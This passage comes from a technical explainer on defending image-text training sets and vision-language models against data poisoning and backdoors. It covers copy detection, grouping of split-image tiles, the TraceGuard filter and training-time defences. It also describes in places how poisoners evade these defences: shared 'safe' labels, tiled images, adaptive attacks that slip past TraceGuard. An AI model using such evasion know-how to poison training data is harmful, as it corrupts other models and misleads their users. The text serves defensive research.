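A shared caption is harder for a poisoner to avoid, because the known cases of visual stitching relied on one. In the experiments with invented codes, a search for identical text would have found all the tiles of a picture and nothing else. In the safety experiment, the same search would have found every sample labelled "safe". Comparing text embeddings also finds captions with slightly different wording, but makes the groups even larger. Combining links makes them smaller. The retailer in the earlier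 example might have thousands of pictures labelled "safe", but its 300 sellers supplied only 50 pictures each on average, so a group defined by both seller and label is small enough to examine.

Software can also link samples by comparing their images. If two crops of one photograph overlap, it can recognise the shared area. Tiles from a grid don't overlap, but neighbouring tiles have matching edges, so a shadow cut off in one continues in the next. Colour, lighting and grain are also often similar across the whole picture. Resizing and compression weaken these clues, and a tile of bare wall has few of them.

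A developer who has the complete picture can compare fragments with it instead of with one another. This suits a company that wants to keep particular protected pictures out of its data. It doesn't help with a harmful picture the developer has never seen or has only as a hash.

### How copy detection works

A perceptual hash summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture. Aubin and colleagues used one called pHash for MONET. It shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, measures how strongly 64 broad patterns are present, and records a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the others. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, works similarly but produces 256 bits.

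The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which their bits differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in 128 bits on average, and PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match.

Copy-detection embeddings can tolerate larger changes. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, introduced SSCD, the model that Aubin and colleagues used after pHash. Its training makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring it, and teaches the model to give both versions similar embeddings. For a version i and its partner j, training tries to reduce

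loss = −log [ exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ik) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings divided by a small constant. The sum covers every image k in the batch except i, so it includes i's partner. The loss is low only if the partner is much more similar to i than the other images are. A second term pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other pictures. Two photographs of different dogs should therefore end up far apart, whereas a model trained to recognise dogs would put them close together.

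A set of one million samples contains about 500 billion pairs, so developers use a search index that finds the likely nearest neighbours without comparing every pair. Aubin and colleagues retrieved 64 neighbours for each image, linked the pairs that passed their similarity threshold and merged the linked pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and C don't match. This chaining might let a developer connect the tiles of a split picture, but a single false link can merge two unrelated groups.

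The computing time is acceptable for a large project. Deduplication took 2% to 3% of the roughly 175,000 GPU hours used for MONET, or about 3,500 to 5,300 hours. The SSCD step removed 5.22 million images.

A developer looking for fragments would record which samples were in each cluster and how many flags those samples had, instead of deleting the duplicates. The flagged tiles have to stay in the data until the flags are counted, but MONET's safety filter removed flagged images before the SSCD search.

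False links are common enough to cause trouble. SSCD gave a similarity of 0.92 to two bar charts that used the same template but showed unrelated data. pHash matched pictures of a shoe, a memory card and a pill because each object was centred on a white background. Such an error removes a few useful pictures in deduplication, but in grouping it could put the product photographs of many honest sellers into one suspicious cluster.

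### Results on cropped images

PDQ is almost useless for finding the source of a small tile. Dalins and colleagues tested it on 225,887 images of child abuse from Australian police investigations. When they changed only the file format, 99.96% of the images still matched. Cropping away less than 5% of the picture was enough to push the distance above 30, and cropping away about 20% brought it close to the distance between unrelated pictures. A tile from a four-by-four grid lacks 94% of the original, and one from an eight-by-eight grid lacks 98%.

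Some other hashes tolerate cropping better but are more likely to confuse unrelated pictures. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports that cropping a picture changed an average of 33% of the bits in its PDQ hash, 17% with pHash and 6% with Apple's NeuralHash. But among randomly paired cropped pictures, the closest pair differed in 29% of the bits with PDQ and only 8% with NeuralHash. *Needle In A Haystack, Fast* (2022) describes a crop-resistant method that hashes several segments of each image and accepts a match if enough of them agree, but a small tile may not contain even one complete segment.

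SSCD, too, has trouble detecting copied content that fills only a small part of a collage. Pizzi and colleagues write that this is because one embedding has to describe the whole image, and they suggest that such cases may need methods that compare local details. SSCD can also mistake separate photographs of the same landmark for copies.

Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, compared two designs for detecting copied pictures. A descriptor, like SSCD, turns each picture into one embedding, which makes searching fast. A matcher processes two pictures together to determine whether they share copied content. They tested both on a standard collection with one million reference pictures. When thresholds were set so that 90% of reported matches were correct, their best descriptor found 68% of the copies and their best matcher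 found 84%.

These rates cover many kinds of edit. Recall on small crops alone is probably lower, because Lu and colleagues describe small copied regions as a significant challenge. They raised the matcher's recall from 80% to 84% by comparing 26 regions of one picture with 10 of the other, but this took 260 times as much computation. A matcher is also too slow to check every pair in a large data set, so a descriptor first has to produce a shortlist. If the descriptor misses a tile, the matcher never examines it.

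*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with image regions closer in size to a tile. The researchers cut out a region covering 10% of a picture and gave an image model both the region and the complete picture. The model divided each into small patches, and the researchers checked whether the best match for each patch of the region lay in the right part of the picture. It did for 25%, 30% and 41% of the patches in three versions of a mid-sized model, compared with about 10% for random choice.

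So a small crop keeps only a little usable information, even when the model is given the right source picture instead of having to find it among millions. This experiment used general models, and a model trained to detect copies might do better. But a tile from a four-by-four grid covers only 6% of the picture, and one from an eight-by-eight grid covers less than 2%.

These studies compare altered copies or crops with a source picture, but someone screening a training set for fragments usually has only the tiles, without the source picture. SSCD is trained to match random crops of the same picture, so it may have learned to connect some pieces that barely overlap. It is unclear whether that is enough to connect tiles, so caption and contributor currently look like more dependable links than image similarity.

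### Counting flags in a group

Once the groups exist, even a weak classifier can become much more useful. Suppose that it flags 9% of the tiles from a harmful picture, as in Zhou and colleagues' eight-by-eight test, and 1% of ordinary samples. Suppose also that every group contains exactly 64 related samples and that each flag is independent of the others. If the chance of a flag is p, the chance of at least one in a group is

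1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

This gives 99.8% for a harmful group and 47% for an ordinary one. More generally, the chance of at least m flags is

1 − Σ C(64, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁴⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to m − 1

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from 64. Requiring more flags greatly reduces the false alarms:

| Flags required | Harmful groups caught | Ordinary groups caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.8% | 47% |
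| At least 2 | 98.2% | 13.5% |
| At least 3 | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| At least 4 | 83.9% | 0.4% |

A set of one million samples would contain 15,625 such groups. If 20 of them were harmful, the rule of three would flag about 19 of those and about 414 ordinary groups, which is few enough for staff to review. Deleting every flagged group without review would remove about 26,500 ordinary samples, while the classifier alone would remove about 10,000.

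The 1% rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Google's ShieldGemma 2 flagged 4% of the harmless pictures in one outside test collection. At that rate, the rule of three would flag 47% of ordinary groups, no better than the rule of one in the table.

The expected number of flags also grows with group size. In an ordinary group of 640 samples, the classifier would raise more than six flags on average, so the rule of three would catch 95% of such groups. A developer therefore has to compare each group's flag count with the number expected for its size.

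### Why practice will be worse

The flags on tiles from one picture are not independent, because some pictures have far more revealing tiles than others. If the classifier flags 17% of the tiles from half of the harmful pictures and 1% of the tiles from the other half, the average is still 9%. But the rule of three now catches only 51% of the harmful groups instead of 93.5%, because it finds nearly all the pictures in the first half and almost none in the second.

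Flags on ordinary samples cluster too. If the classifier flags 20% of samples from the one contributor in 20 who sends medical or news pictures, and none from the others, the average is again 1%. Requiring three flags would then catch 5% of ordinary groups, always from the same honest contributors, and requiring four would catch almost as many.

Real groups will also be incomplete. If the search finds only 32 of a picture's 64 tiles, the chance of at least three flags falls to 56%, and with 16 tiles it falls to 17%. Groups that are too large also make the picture harder to detect. If its 64 tiles were in a group of 6,400 samples all labeled "safe", the classifier would raise about 69 flags, compared with about 64 in an ordinary group of the same size. That difference is well within normal variation.

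Starting from the flagged samples takes less work than grouping the whole data set. A classifier that flags 1% of one million samples gives about 10,000 starting points. For each one, the developer can look up samples from the same contributor, samples with the same caption and the nearest neighbours by embedding. This method would miss any picture whose tiles all pass the classifier, but so would the rule of three.

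### Reassembling the picture

If a group contains most of the tiles from a grid, a program could try to reassemble them like a jigsaw puzzle. It would compare the right edge of each tile with the left edge of every other tile, do the same for bottom and top edges, and join the best fits. If this worked, an ordinary classifier could then judge the reassembled image, which existing tools handle much better than separate tiles.

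Reassembling only part of an image might be enough, since the OpenAI tool flagged larger tiles more often than small ones. Misplaced tiles in plain areas would hardly matter, because swapping two tiles of bare wall doesn't change what the picture shows. Zhou and colleagues did not try reassembly, so these expectations are untested on their tiles.

Reassembling an image takes far less computation if the developer has already found the group of samples it was split across. A group of 64 tiles requires 2 × 64 × 63 = 8,064 edge comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. Without groups, a set of one million samples would require about two trillion. Reassembly is therefore practical only after the developer has used a shared caption or contributor to narrow the search.

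If the edges are too damaged to match, the developer can still show a reviewer all the pictures from a group on one page. A reviewer who sees 58 tiles with the same reddish light, pieces of the same clothing and several dark stains may guess what they show without arranging them.

None of this works well against SilentBadDiffusion, the attack on image generators that places each element of a protected picture in a new scene. Every poisoned sample is a complete picture with its own background, so its edges don't continue in any other sample, and no arrangement of the samples produces the original. Searching from the original is also unlikely to find the samples, because Wang and colleagues kept the samples' SSCD similarity to the original low.

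A developer could look for the same element in several pictures, but Pizzi and colleagues found that SSCD has difficulty with this kind of partial copy. The matcher by Lu and colleagues is better suited to it because its training included objects cut out of one picture and pasted into another. The matcher still depends on a shortlist that contains the right pairs.

Grouping samples by contributor may bring the related ones together, but the reviewer still has to know what to look for. A reviewer who has the protected picture can check whether one contributor's samples together contain all its main elements. Without it, the reviewer would see only unremarkable pictures with correct captions.

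## Filtering on patterns across the whole data set

Grouping related samples helps only if a classifier flags something in a group or a reviewer knows what to look for. A corpus-level filter can work without either, because it checks for suspicious relations between samples, whatever their images show. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, is one such filter for image-text data. It runs before training and works without information about the poisoner's goal or how much of the data is poisoned.

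### Why poisoned samples should leave a pattern

Once poisoners know what a filter detects, they can usually adjust their samples to avoid it. Li and colleagues therefore asked what a poisoner can't change without weakening the attack. A few hundred poisoned samples may have to change a model that also trains on a hundred thousand clean ones. The clean samples push the model in many directions, depending on their content. The poisoned samples can have a noticeable effect only if they push it in the same direction as one another.

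Li and colleagues write the effect of the poison as

ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z)

ΔJ is the increase in the behaviour the poisoner wants, and ε is the poisoned share of the data. Each z is a pattern that several poisoned samples share, such as a trigger or a false link between two subjects, and I(z) is the combined effect of those samples on that behaviour. R covers everything this approximation leaves out. If R alone is too small to make the attack succeed, the attack can succeed only if at least one pattern has a non-negligible positive I(z).

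I(z) depends on how many of the poisoned samples carry the pattern and on whether their effects add up or cancel out. For a single layer of the model, the effects of two samples agree to this extent:

agreement = (similarity of the inputs) × (similarity of the output changes)

Suppose two similar photographs of dogs are both captioned "cat". If their inputs have a similarity of 0.8 and their output changes have a similarity of 0.9, the agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a dog and a bus with the same caption, the inputs might have a similarity of only 0.1, so the agreement would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

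This argument does not prove that a filter can find the poison. A defender who hasn't trained the model can't measure these effects, so TraceGuard measures image-text relations that should accompany the effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether those relations separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

### The six features

TraceGuard uses a public CLIP model to turn every image and text into an embedding. For each sample, it finds the ten nearest images and, separately, the ten nearest texts. In ordinary data, the two searches tend to return results about the same subject, because images that resemble a beach photograph mostly have captions about beaches.

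Neighbor Support measures whether this holds for a given sample. In the image-to-text direction, the formula for sample i is

S(i) = (1/k) Σ sim(text of i, text of j)

where j runs over the k samples whose images are nearest to image i, and sim is cosine similarity. Suppose k is 3 and the sample is a photograph of a dog on a beach. If its caption is "a dog running on sand", its similarities to the captions of the three nearest pictures might be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so its support is 0.7. With the caption "a red sports car", the similarities might be 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the support falls to 0.1. Low support is suspicious. A second feature reverses the direction by finding the nearest texts and averaging the similarity of their images.

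The Image-Text Support Gap adjusts for how close the neighbours are. If the three nearest pictures have an average similarity of 0.9 to the dog photograph, the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 with the right caption and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the wrong one. TraceGuard calculates the gap in both directions and keeps the larger. A rare picture with no close neighbours may have low support but a small gap.

Neighbor Disagreement compares two sets of samples: the text neighbours of a sample's image neighbours, and the image neighbours of its text neighbours. The feature is high when the two sets differ, which can happen if the sample's image is close to images of one subject but its caption is close to texts about another.

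The other two features concern short phrases. Text-Span Frequency is the share of the data set that contains the most common phrase in a sample's text, which matters because a poisoner may repeat the same words many times. Text-Span Erasure Gain is calculated by removing one phrase at a time and recalculating the support. A high gain means the text fits its neighbours much better without one of its phrases.

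Harmless samples can also score high on any of these measures. For example, captions repeat stock phrases, and a picture of an unusual subject may have neighbours with very different texts.

To check the premise, Li and colleagues weakened five attacks without changing the share of poisoned samples. Stronger attacks generally produced samples further from the clean ones, but the most useful feature varied by attack. The researchers set each threshold so that 5% of clean samples exceeded it. Neighbor Disagreement found 90% of the poisoned samples in Shadowcast, an attack that uses individually plausible image-text pairs to teach a VLM to mistake one subject for another. Text-Span Frequency found only 2% of those samples, but it found every poisoned sample in an attack that used a trigger word. For BadCLIP, a backdoor attack on CLIP-type models, the best feature found 28% of the poisoned samples.

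### From rankings to a removal list

The features have different scales, so TraceGuard ranks the samples on each feature instead of comparing raw values. It then combines the six features into five rankings. The first merges the two directions of Neighbor Support, and the second uses Neighbor Disagreement alone. The third combines Text-Span Erasure Gain with Text-Span Frequency, and the fourth combines Text-Span Erasure Gain with the Image-Text Support Gap. The fifth uses each sample's most suspicious position under any feature.

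TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings have a sample in their top 10%. A harmless but unusual sample may come near the top of one ranking, but a sample near the top of four is more suspicious. The count is not a probability of poisoning, because the rankings share features and so tend to agree.

One ranking becomes the main one, normally the one whose top samples also have the highest counts. TraceGuard has to decide how far down this ranking to cut. It tries fixed fractions of the data set, from 1% to 70%, and calculates a contrast c for each, which is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among the fractions p with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the largest value of

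p × (c − 2)

If the contrast is 3.2 for the top 5%, 2.8 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%, the formula gives 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04. TraceGuard cuts at 10% because it has the highest value. The formula gives a higher value to a larger list as long as its samples still stand out clearly from the rest.

This list is provisional. TraceGuard next looks for phrases that many of the listed samples share but that are uncommon in the whole data set. All samples containing those phrases, including samples below the cut, form an alternative list. If no phrase qualifies, TraceGuard can instead form an alternative list from a small group of samples with the highest values for a feature, provided the values drop sharply just below that group. It then removes the samples on the alternative list with the highest contrast, or those on the provisional list if no alternative qualifies.

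For MP-Nav, another attack that swaps one subject for another, the provisional list contained 5% of the poisoned samples and 20% of the clean ones. After this step, the final list contained all of the poisoned samples and 4.4% of the clean ones.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations. Eight target contrastive training or image retrieval, nine target the fine-tuning of VLMs, and two come from research on models that learn from images alone. They used the same thresholds for all 19. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

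Versatile Data Cleanser (*VDC*, 2023) had the highest average recall of the competing filters in Li and colleagues' tests. It removed 46.9% of the poisoned samples and 23.0% of the clean ones. It judges each sample separately by generating questions about the label, having a multimodal model answer them from the image, and scoring how well the answers fit the label.

The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each filter removed for five of the attacks. Targeted Poisoning gives a chosen picture the wrong label, and BadCLIP++ is a stealthier successor to BadCLIP. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisons the pretraining of CLIP-type models through captions.

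| | Agreement score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 100% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average recall, all 19 attacks | 36.5% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| Average clean false-positive rate | 4.6% | 23.0% | 5.4% |

The agreement score caught none of the Shadowcast or MP-Nav samples, because those attacks use plausible image-text pairs with little mismatch to detect. When the text clearly didn't fit the image, the score worked about as well as TraceGuard, even though it is a much simpler filter.

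One agreement result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In the main comparison, the score removed 98% of BadCLIP's poisoned samples and 3.6% of the clean ones. But in the experiment with weakened attacks, it detected only 2% of the poisoned samples from the full-strength BadCLIP attack, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data. The attack success rate was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks. To check that the low rates didn't come simply from training on less data, they removed the same number of samples at random for three of the attacks. For BadCLIP++, random removal left a success rate of 89%, compared with 4% after TraceGuard.

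Filtering sometimes made the model less accurate at its normal task, by 18.8 percentage points with Shadowcast and 14.2 with MP-Nav. Mistaken removals were probably not the main reason, because accuracy fell about as much when the researchers removed all the poisoned samples and no clean ones.

### Filters that look for outliers

Some other corpus-level filters assume that poisoned samples lie apart from the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter that trains a CLIP-type model on the suspect data, then scores how far each image stands out from its local neighbourhood. To save time, it compares each image with random subsets of the data instead of the whole set. In Li and colleagues' tests, this filter removed only 7.4% of the poisoned samples on average.

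Similar filters did badly on another type of training data. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested three outlier filters with two CLIP models on preference data, in which each sample has an image, a question, a better answer and a worse answer. The poisoned images looked normal, and the better answer was always the right one. When the best filter removed 5% of the samples, it found 4.88% of the poisoned ones, slightly fewer than random removal would be expected to. When it removed 10%, it found 12.93%.

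The other two filters found less than 1% of the poisoned samples even when they removed 10% of the data, so they rated these samples as more normal than most clean ones. A likely reason is that the poisoned images in each test showed the same kind of subject, such as cars, and lay close to one another, so a filter that looks for isolated samples would pass them. Jian and Yang did not test TraceGuard, which looks for relations between images and texts and might behave differently.

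Li and colleagues describe several more filters that they left out of their comparison. LEMoN uses neighbours among images and texts to find wrong captions, much as Neighbor Support does. BYE first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then groups samples by how the model's attention spreads over them. ASSET separates clean from poisoned samples through an optimisation procedure and automatically determines how many to remove. Without a comparison on the same attacks, a developer can't tell whether any of these filters would outperform TraceGuard.

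### Where TraceGuard fails

High recall did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP samples, but the attack success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, the researchers removed only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed every poisoned sample, the rate fell to 1.6%.

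The results also depend heavily on the make-up of the data set. In the main comparison, TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ sample, although the published figures imply that only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. Li and colleagues then drew new samples to vary the poisoned share. At each of four rates between zero and 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but missed all the poison. They do not explain why it succeeded at 0.3% in the first test but failed at similar or higher rates in the second. More poison didn't always make detection easier. In an attack that uses an everyday concept as its trigger, recall was 100% when 10% of the data was poisoned and 3% when 20% was.

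Other attacks in the same data can also hide a pattern. When a data set contained BadCLIP++ and one other attack, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ samples but only 5% of the other attack's. When the set contained BadCLIP++ and three other attacks, TraceGuard found less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ samples. TraceGuard produces a single removal list, so it may remove one group of poisoned samples and leave another.

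Changing the embedding model had an even larger effect. Li and colleagues repeated the tests on all 19 attacks with four other public models. The table's averages for those four models are calculated from their results for each attack.

| Embedding model | Average recall | Average clean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 6.4% |
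| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 12.7% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 9.1% |

The large effect of changing the embedding model suggests that successful poison does not always leave a clear trace in the data. The thresholds may happen to suit the default model. A developer should therefore treat 98.4% as the result for one combination of settings, and not expect a newer or larger embedding model to improve it.

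TraceGuard also removes samples from data sets that contain no poisoned ones. Even its smallest provisional list contains 1% of the data, and it has no rule for leaving a data set unchanged. It removed between 5% and 10% of the samples from clean sets with a single source. It removed 20% from a clean mixture of four sources, with very uneven losses. CC3M lost 5% of its samples when the researchers tested it alone and 41% when it made up a quarter of the mixture. Developers usually combine sources, so the result for the mixture is more worrying. Running the filter on each source separately might reduce the losses, but could also split up a group of poisoned samples spread over several sources.

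Finally, Li and colleagues tested poisoners who knew exactly how TraceGuard works, and found that evading it weakened some attacks but not others. One change to BadCLIP++, made to evade the filter, reduced recall from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success rate before any filtering also fell from 87% to 8%. As the premise implies, hiding the pattern made the attack weaker. In a different attack, on an image-retrieval model, a change reduced recall from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack. After filtering, the changed version succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the original.

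### How many of the removed samples are poisoned

Suppose a data set has 600,000 samples and 0.2% of them are poisoned. That makes 1,200 poisoned samples and 598,800 clean ones. At TraceGuard's average rates, the filter would remove

1,200 × 0.9844 ≈ 1,181 poisoned samples

598,800 × 0.0538 ≈ 32,215 clean samples

Only 1,181 of the 33,396 removed samples (3.5%) would be poisoned, so the developer would lose about 27 clean samples for each poisoned one removed. With VDC's average rates, 0.4% of the removed samples would be poisoned.

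The remaining data would still be much cleaner. About 19 poisoned samples would be left among some 567,000, reducing the poisoned share from 0.2% to about 0.003%. Whether 19 is few enough depends on the attack, as the ToxicTextCLIP result shows.

Reviewing the removed samples by hand would be slow and might not help, since many of the poisoned pairs look normal. The developer may have to discard them all without review. Li and colleagues warn against treating removal as proof of malice, and on these figures nearly everyone whose samples the filter removed would be innocent.

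The retailer in the earlier example, with 50,000 pairs, could probably accept losing about 2,700 clean ones. The company that pretrains a model on a billion pairs would lose about 54 million. It would also need far more computing time. On the largest set in the study, about 592,000 samples, the main steps took between three and four hours. The time needed to compute embeddings and initial scores grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so on the same hardware a billion pairs would take more than three months. TraceGuard's accuracy at that size is unknown.

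### What the filter might detect in split images

None of the 19 attacks used split images, so TraceGuard's performance on fragments has to be estimated from how its features work.

The premise only partly fits fragments. Tiles with the same label should push the model's output in the same direction, but a wall, a sleeve and a dark patch look very different. The formula for agreement between two samples multiplies by the similarity of their inputs, so agreement between such tiles should be weak. Visual stitching works anyway, perhaps because many small effects add up, or because the model represents the tiles as more alike than they look. Either way, the pattern may be fainter than in attacks that repeat similar pictures.

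The features have the best chance when each picture has its own invented code, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with harmless pictures. For a tile of bare wall, the nearest images are probably other walls, whose captions about rooms and paint have little in common with the code, so image-to-text support is low. The nearest texts come from other tiles of the same picture and are identical, with a similarity of 1. If the images of those tiles have an average similarity of 0.5 to the wall, the support gap is at least 0.5. Neighbor Support and the gap measure this kind of mismatch, in which unlike images share one text.

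Text-Span Frequency would not help, because a code that appears 58 times in a million samples is much rarer than ordinary phrases. The search for shared phrases could find tiles that the rankings missed, but only if the codes appeared in enough of the provisional list. For a set of one million, the smallest list has 10,000 samples. All 58 surviving tiles of one picture would make up 0.6% of it, and the 1,165 tiles from 20 pictures would make up about 12%. A small attack could therefore go unnoticed even if every tile ranked high. A simple search for unusual repeated texts would find the codes with less effort and wouldn't remove 5% of the clean data.

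Poisoned samples are harder to detect when they carry a common label such as "safe". Suppose the tile of wall shares that label with thousands of harmless pictures. The nearest images are other walls, nearly all labelled "safe", so image-to-text support is close to 1 and the tile looks normal. The ten nearest texts are an arbitrary selection from thousands of identical labels, attached to pictures of shoes, lamps and gardens. Text-to-image support is therefore low for clean and poisoned samples alike, and the rankings don't separate them. The tiles most likely to stand out are those that resemble pictures labelled "unsafe", and a content classifier would probably have flagged many of those already.

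SilentBadDiffusion would probably also be difficult to detect, because its captions fit their pictures, so the neighbours should agree. If many captions use the same unusual words for an element, the search for shared phrases might connect those captions. Li and colleagues tested attacks on contrastive models and VLMs, but none on image generators.

Before relying on a filter, a developer can test it by adding tiles of harmless pictures to a copy of the real data and running the filter with its intended settings. Some tiles would have invented codes as labels, and others would have labels that are common in that data. Because the developer knows which samples are planted, they can measure recall separately for the two kinds of label. The copy should include every source that will go into training, since TraceGuard's results on CC3M changed so much when other sources were present.

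## Defences during training and tests of the finished model

The filter will probably miss some of the test tiles that a developer plants in a copy of the data. Some defences make false links harder for a model to learn, and others repair a model that has already learned them. Researchers developed both for other kinds of poisoning, so developers have to judge their value against fragments by how the defences work.

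### Training that weakens suspicious links

RoCLIP protects a contrastive model by replacing the original captions part of the time. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, observed that early in training, poisoned images and captions do not lie close to others of the same kind. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of captions, about 2% the size of the data set. On every third pass over the data, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. An image of a deer with a false caption about a truck will usually get a caption about deer or something unrelated, so the model is less likely to learn the false link.

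In their main test, the researchers trained on one million pairs and targeted 16 pictures. The undefended model gave 15 of them the false label, while the model trained with RoCLIP gave that label to two. RoCLIP also cut a backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. The defence added about 6% to the training time in a smaller test, but it lowered accuracy at matching pictures to class names on seven of ten collections, by up to five percentage points.

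The same researchers later acknowledged that RoCLIP can substantially reduce a model's performance. Their second method, SafeCLIP (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023, *Better Safe than Sorry*), first trains the model on images and texts separately, so that it learns to represent similar images alike and similar texts alike. After one cautious pass over the complete pairs, SafeCLIP measures how well each image fits its caption. The best-fitting pairs form a "safe" set, which grows as training continues. The model then learns links between images and texts only from this set, while still training on the images and texts of the other pairs separately. In the researchers' own tests, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of both targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks to 0%.

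Like an agreement filter, SafeCLIP would probably set aside many tiles labelled with an invented code or "safe", at least at first. But it might also set aside the harmless samples meant to teach the model what "safe" means. Both methods were designed for contrastive models, but the evidence for visual stitching comes from VLMs.

RobustIT is designed for fine-tuning a VLM. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, leave the image component and most of the language model fixed. They train the adapter that connects the two, along with the layers that turn words into numbers and back. The first part of their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss L:

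total loss = L + α ( ‖H(x) − H(x′)‖² + ‖E(t) − E(t′)‖² )

H(x) is the adapter's representation of an image x, and E(t) is the representation of a text t. The altered image x′ is recoloured or mirrored, and the altered text t′ has some words removed or replaced with synonyms. The penalty, weighted by α, is large when an original and its altered copy have very different representations. A backdoor trigger usually depends on an exact pattern, so it should survive these changes less well than the real content of the picture. The method also suppresses adapter channels that react unusually strongly. Xun and colleagues report that it reduced the success rates of seven attacks to nearly zero, with less than 15% training overhead.

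This method is poorly suited to fragments, because they contain no trigger. A mirrored picture of a sleeve still shows a sleeve, and the penalty encourages the model to treat both versions alike. The second part of the method might help if all the poisoned samples activated the same few channels, but pictures of walls, sleeves and dark patches may not.

### What the protection costs

Li and colleagues tested all three methods alongside TraceGuard. For each attack, they compared the protected model with an undefended one, measuring the attack's success and the model's clean performance (how well it does its normal task). The changes below are in percentage points.

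| Attack | Defence during training | Change in attack | Change in clean performance | Same changes with TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Poison | RoCLIP | −20.8 | −59.0 | −19.8 and −0.5 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | RoCLIP | −92.9 | −17.8 | +0.9 and −1.2 |
| Targeted Poisoning | SafeCLIP | −12.5 | −76.8 | −100 and +1.1 |
| MP-Nav | RobustIT | −94.3 | −36.8 | −93.7 and −14.2 |
| VL-Trojan | RobustIT | −96.6 | −92.4 | −96.1 and −1.2 |
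| Shadowcast | RobustIT | −89.5 | −13.7 | −97.0 and −18.8 |

The VL-Trojan result shows why a low attack success rate is not enough to show that a defence works. RobustIT almost eliminated the attack, but the model also lost nearly all its ability to do its normal task, and a model that no longer works will rarely produce the poisoner's answer.

Defences during training are still useful. RoCLIP stopped the ToxicTextCLIP attack, which TraceGuard did not, and RobustIT reduced clean performance less than TraceGuard did on Shadowcast. Against BadCLIP++, RoCLIP lowered the attack's success by 85.4 points and clean performance by only 5.2.

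Some of these results are far worse than the developers' own. In Li and colleagues' test, RoCLIP had no effect on Targeted Poisoning, and SafeCLIP raised the success rate of a simple patch backdoor by 75 percentage points. Li and colleagues were comparing these defences with their own method, but they used the official code and recommended settings where these were available. They also trained on only 100,000 pairs, but the RoCLIP researchers had reported complete protection in a test of that size. The reason for the difference is unclear, so developers should test a defence on their own model and data before relying on it.

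### Why random cropping is doubtful

Randomly cropping training images can weaken ordinary poisoning, and RoCLIP uses it along with other changes to images and text. In a test with 100,000 pairs, these changes alone reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and the success rate of a backdoor from 42.3% to 0.33%. Cropping may have helped by cutting off the backdoor's trigger, which was in a corner of the image, but the test did not measure the effect of cropping separately.

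A poisoner who splits an image into fragments has already cropped it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that large tiles help a model generalise by acting as data augmentation. Cropping the tiles again would give the model more views with the same label, which could strengthen the link between image and label that the developer wants to weaken.

Random cropping could also make it harder for a model to learn from fragments, because cropping an already small tile might leave too little to learn from. A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model on tiles of harmless pictures with invented codes, one with random cropping and one without, and giving both the name test. Without such a result, random cropping shouldn't count as a defence against fragments.

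### Repair with clean data

A developer who suspects a model is poisoned can train it further on clean data. CleanCLIP does this for contrastive models by combining ordinary image-text training with training on images and texts separately. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it reduced one backdoor's success rate by 91.8 percentage points and slightly improved performance on clean inputs. But it reduced the success rates of five of the other seven attacks by less than five points each. Neither CleanCLIP nor a later variant, CleanerCLIP, had any effect on Targeted Poisoning.

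Repair may also need a great deal of clean data. The SafeCLIP paper describes an earlier method for removing targeted poisoning that used a clean data set as large as the pretraining set. A company with a billion clean pairs would have little reason to train on the suspect ones.

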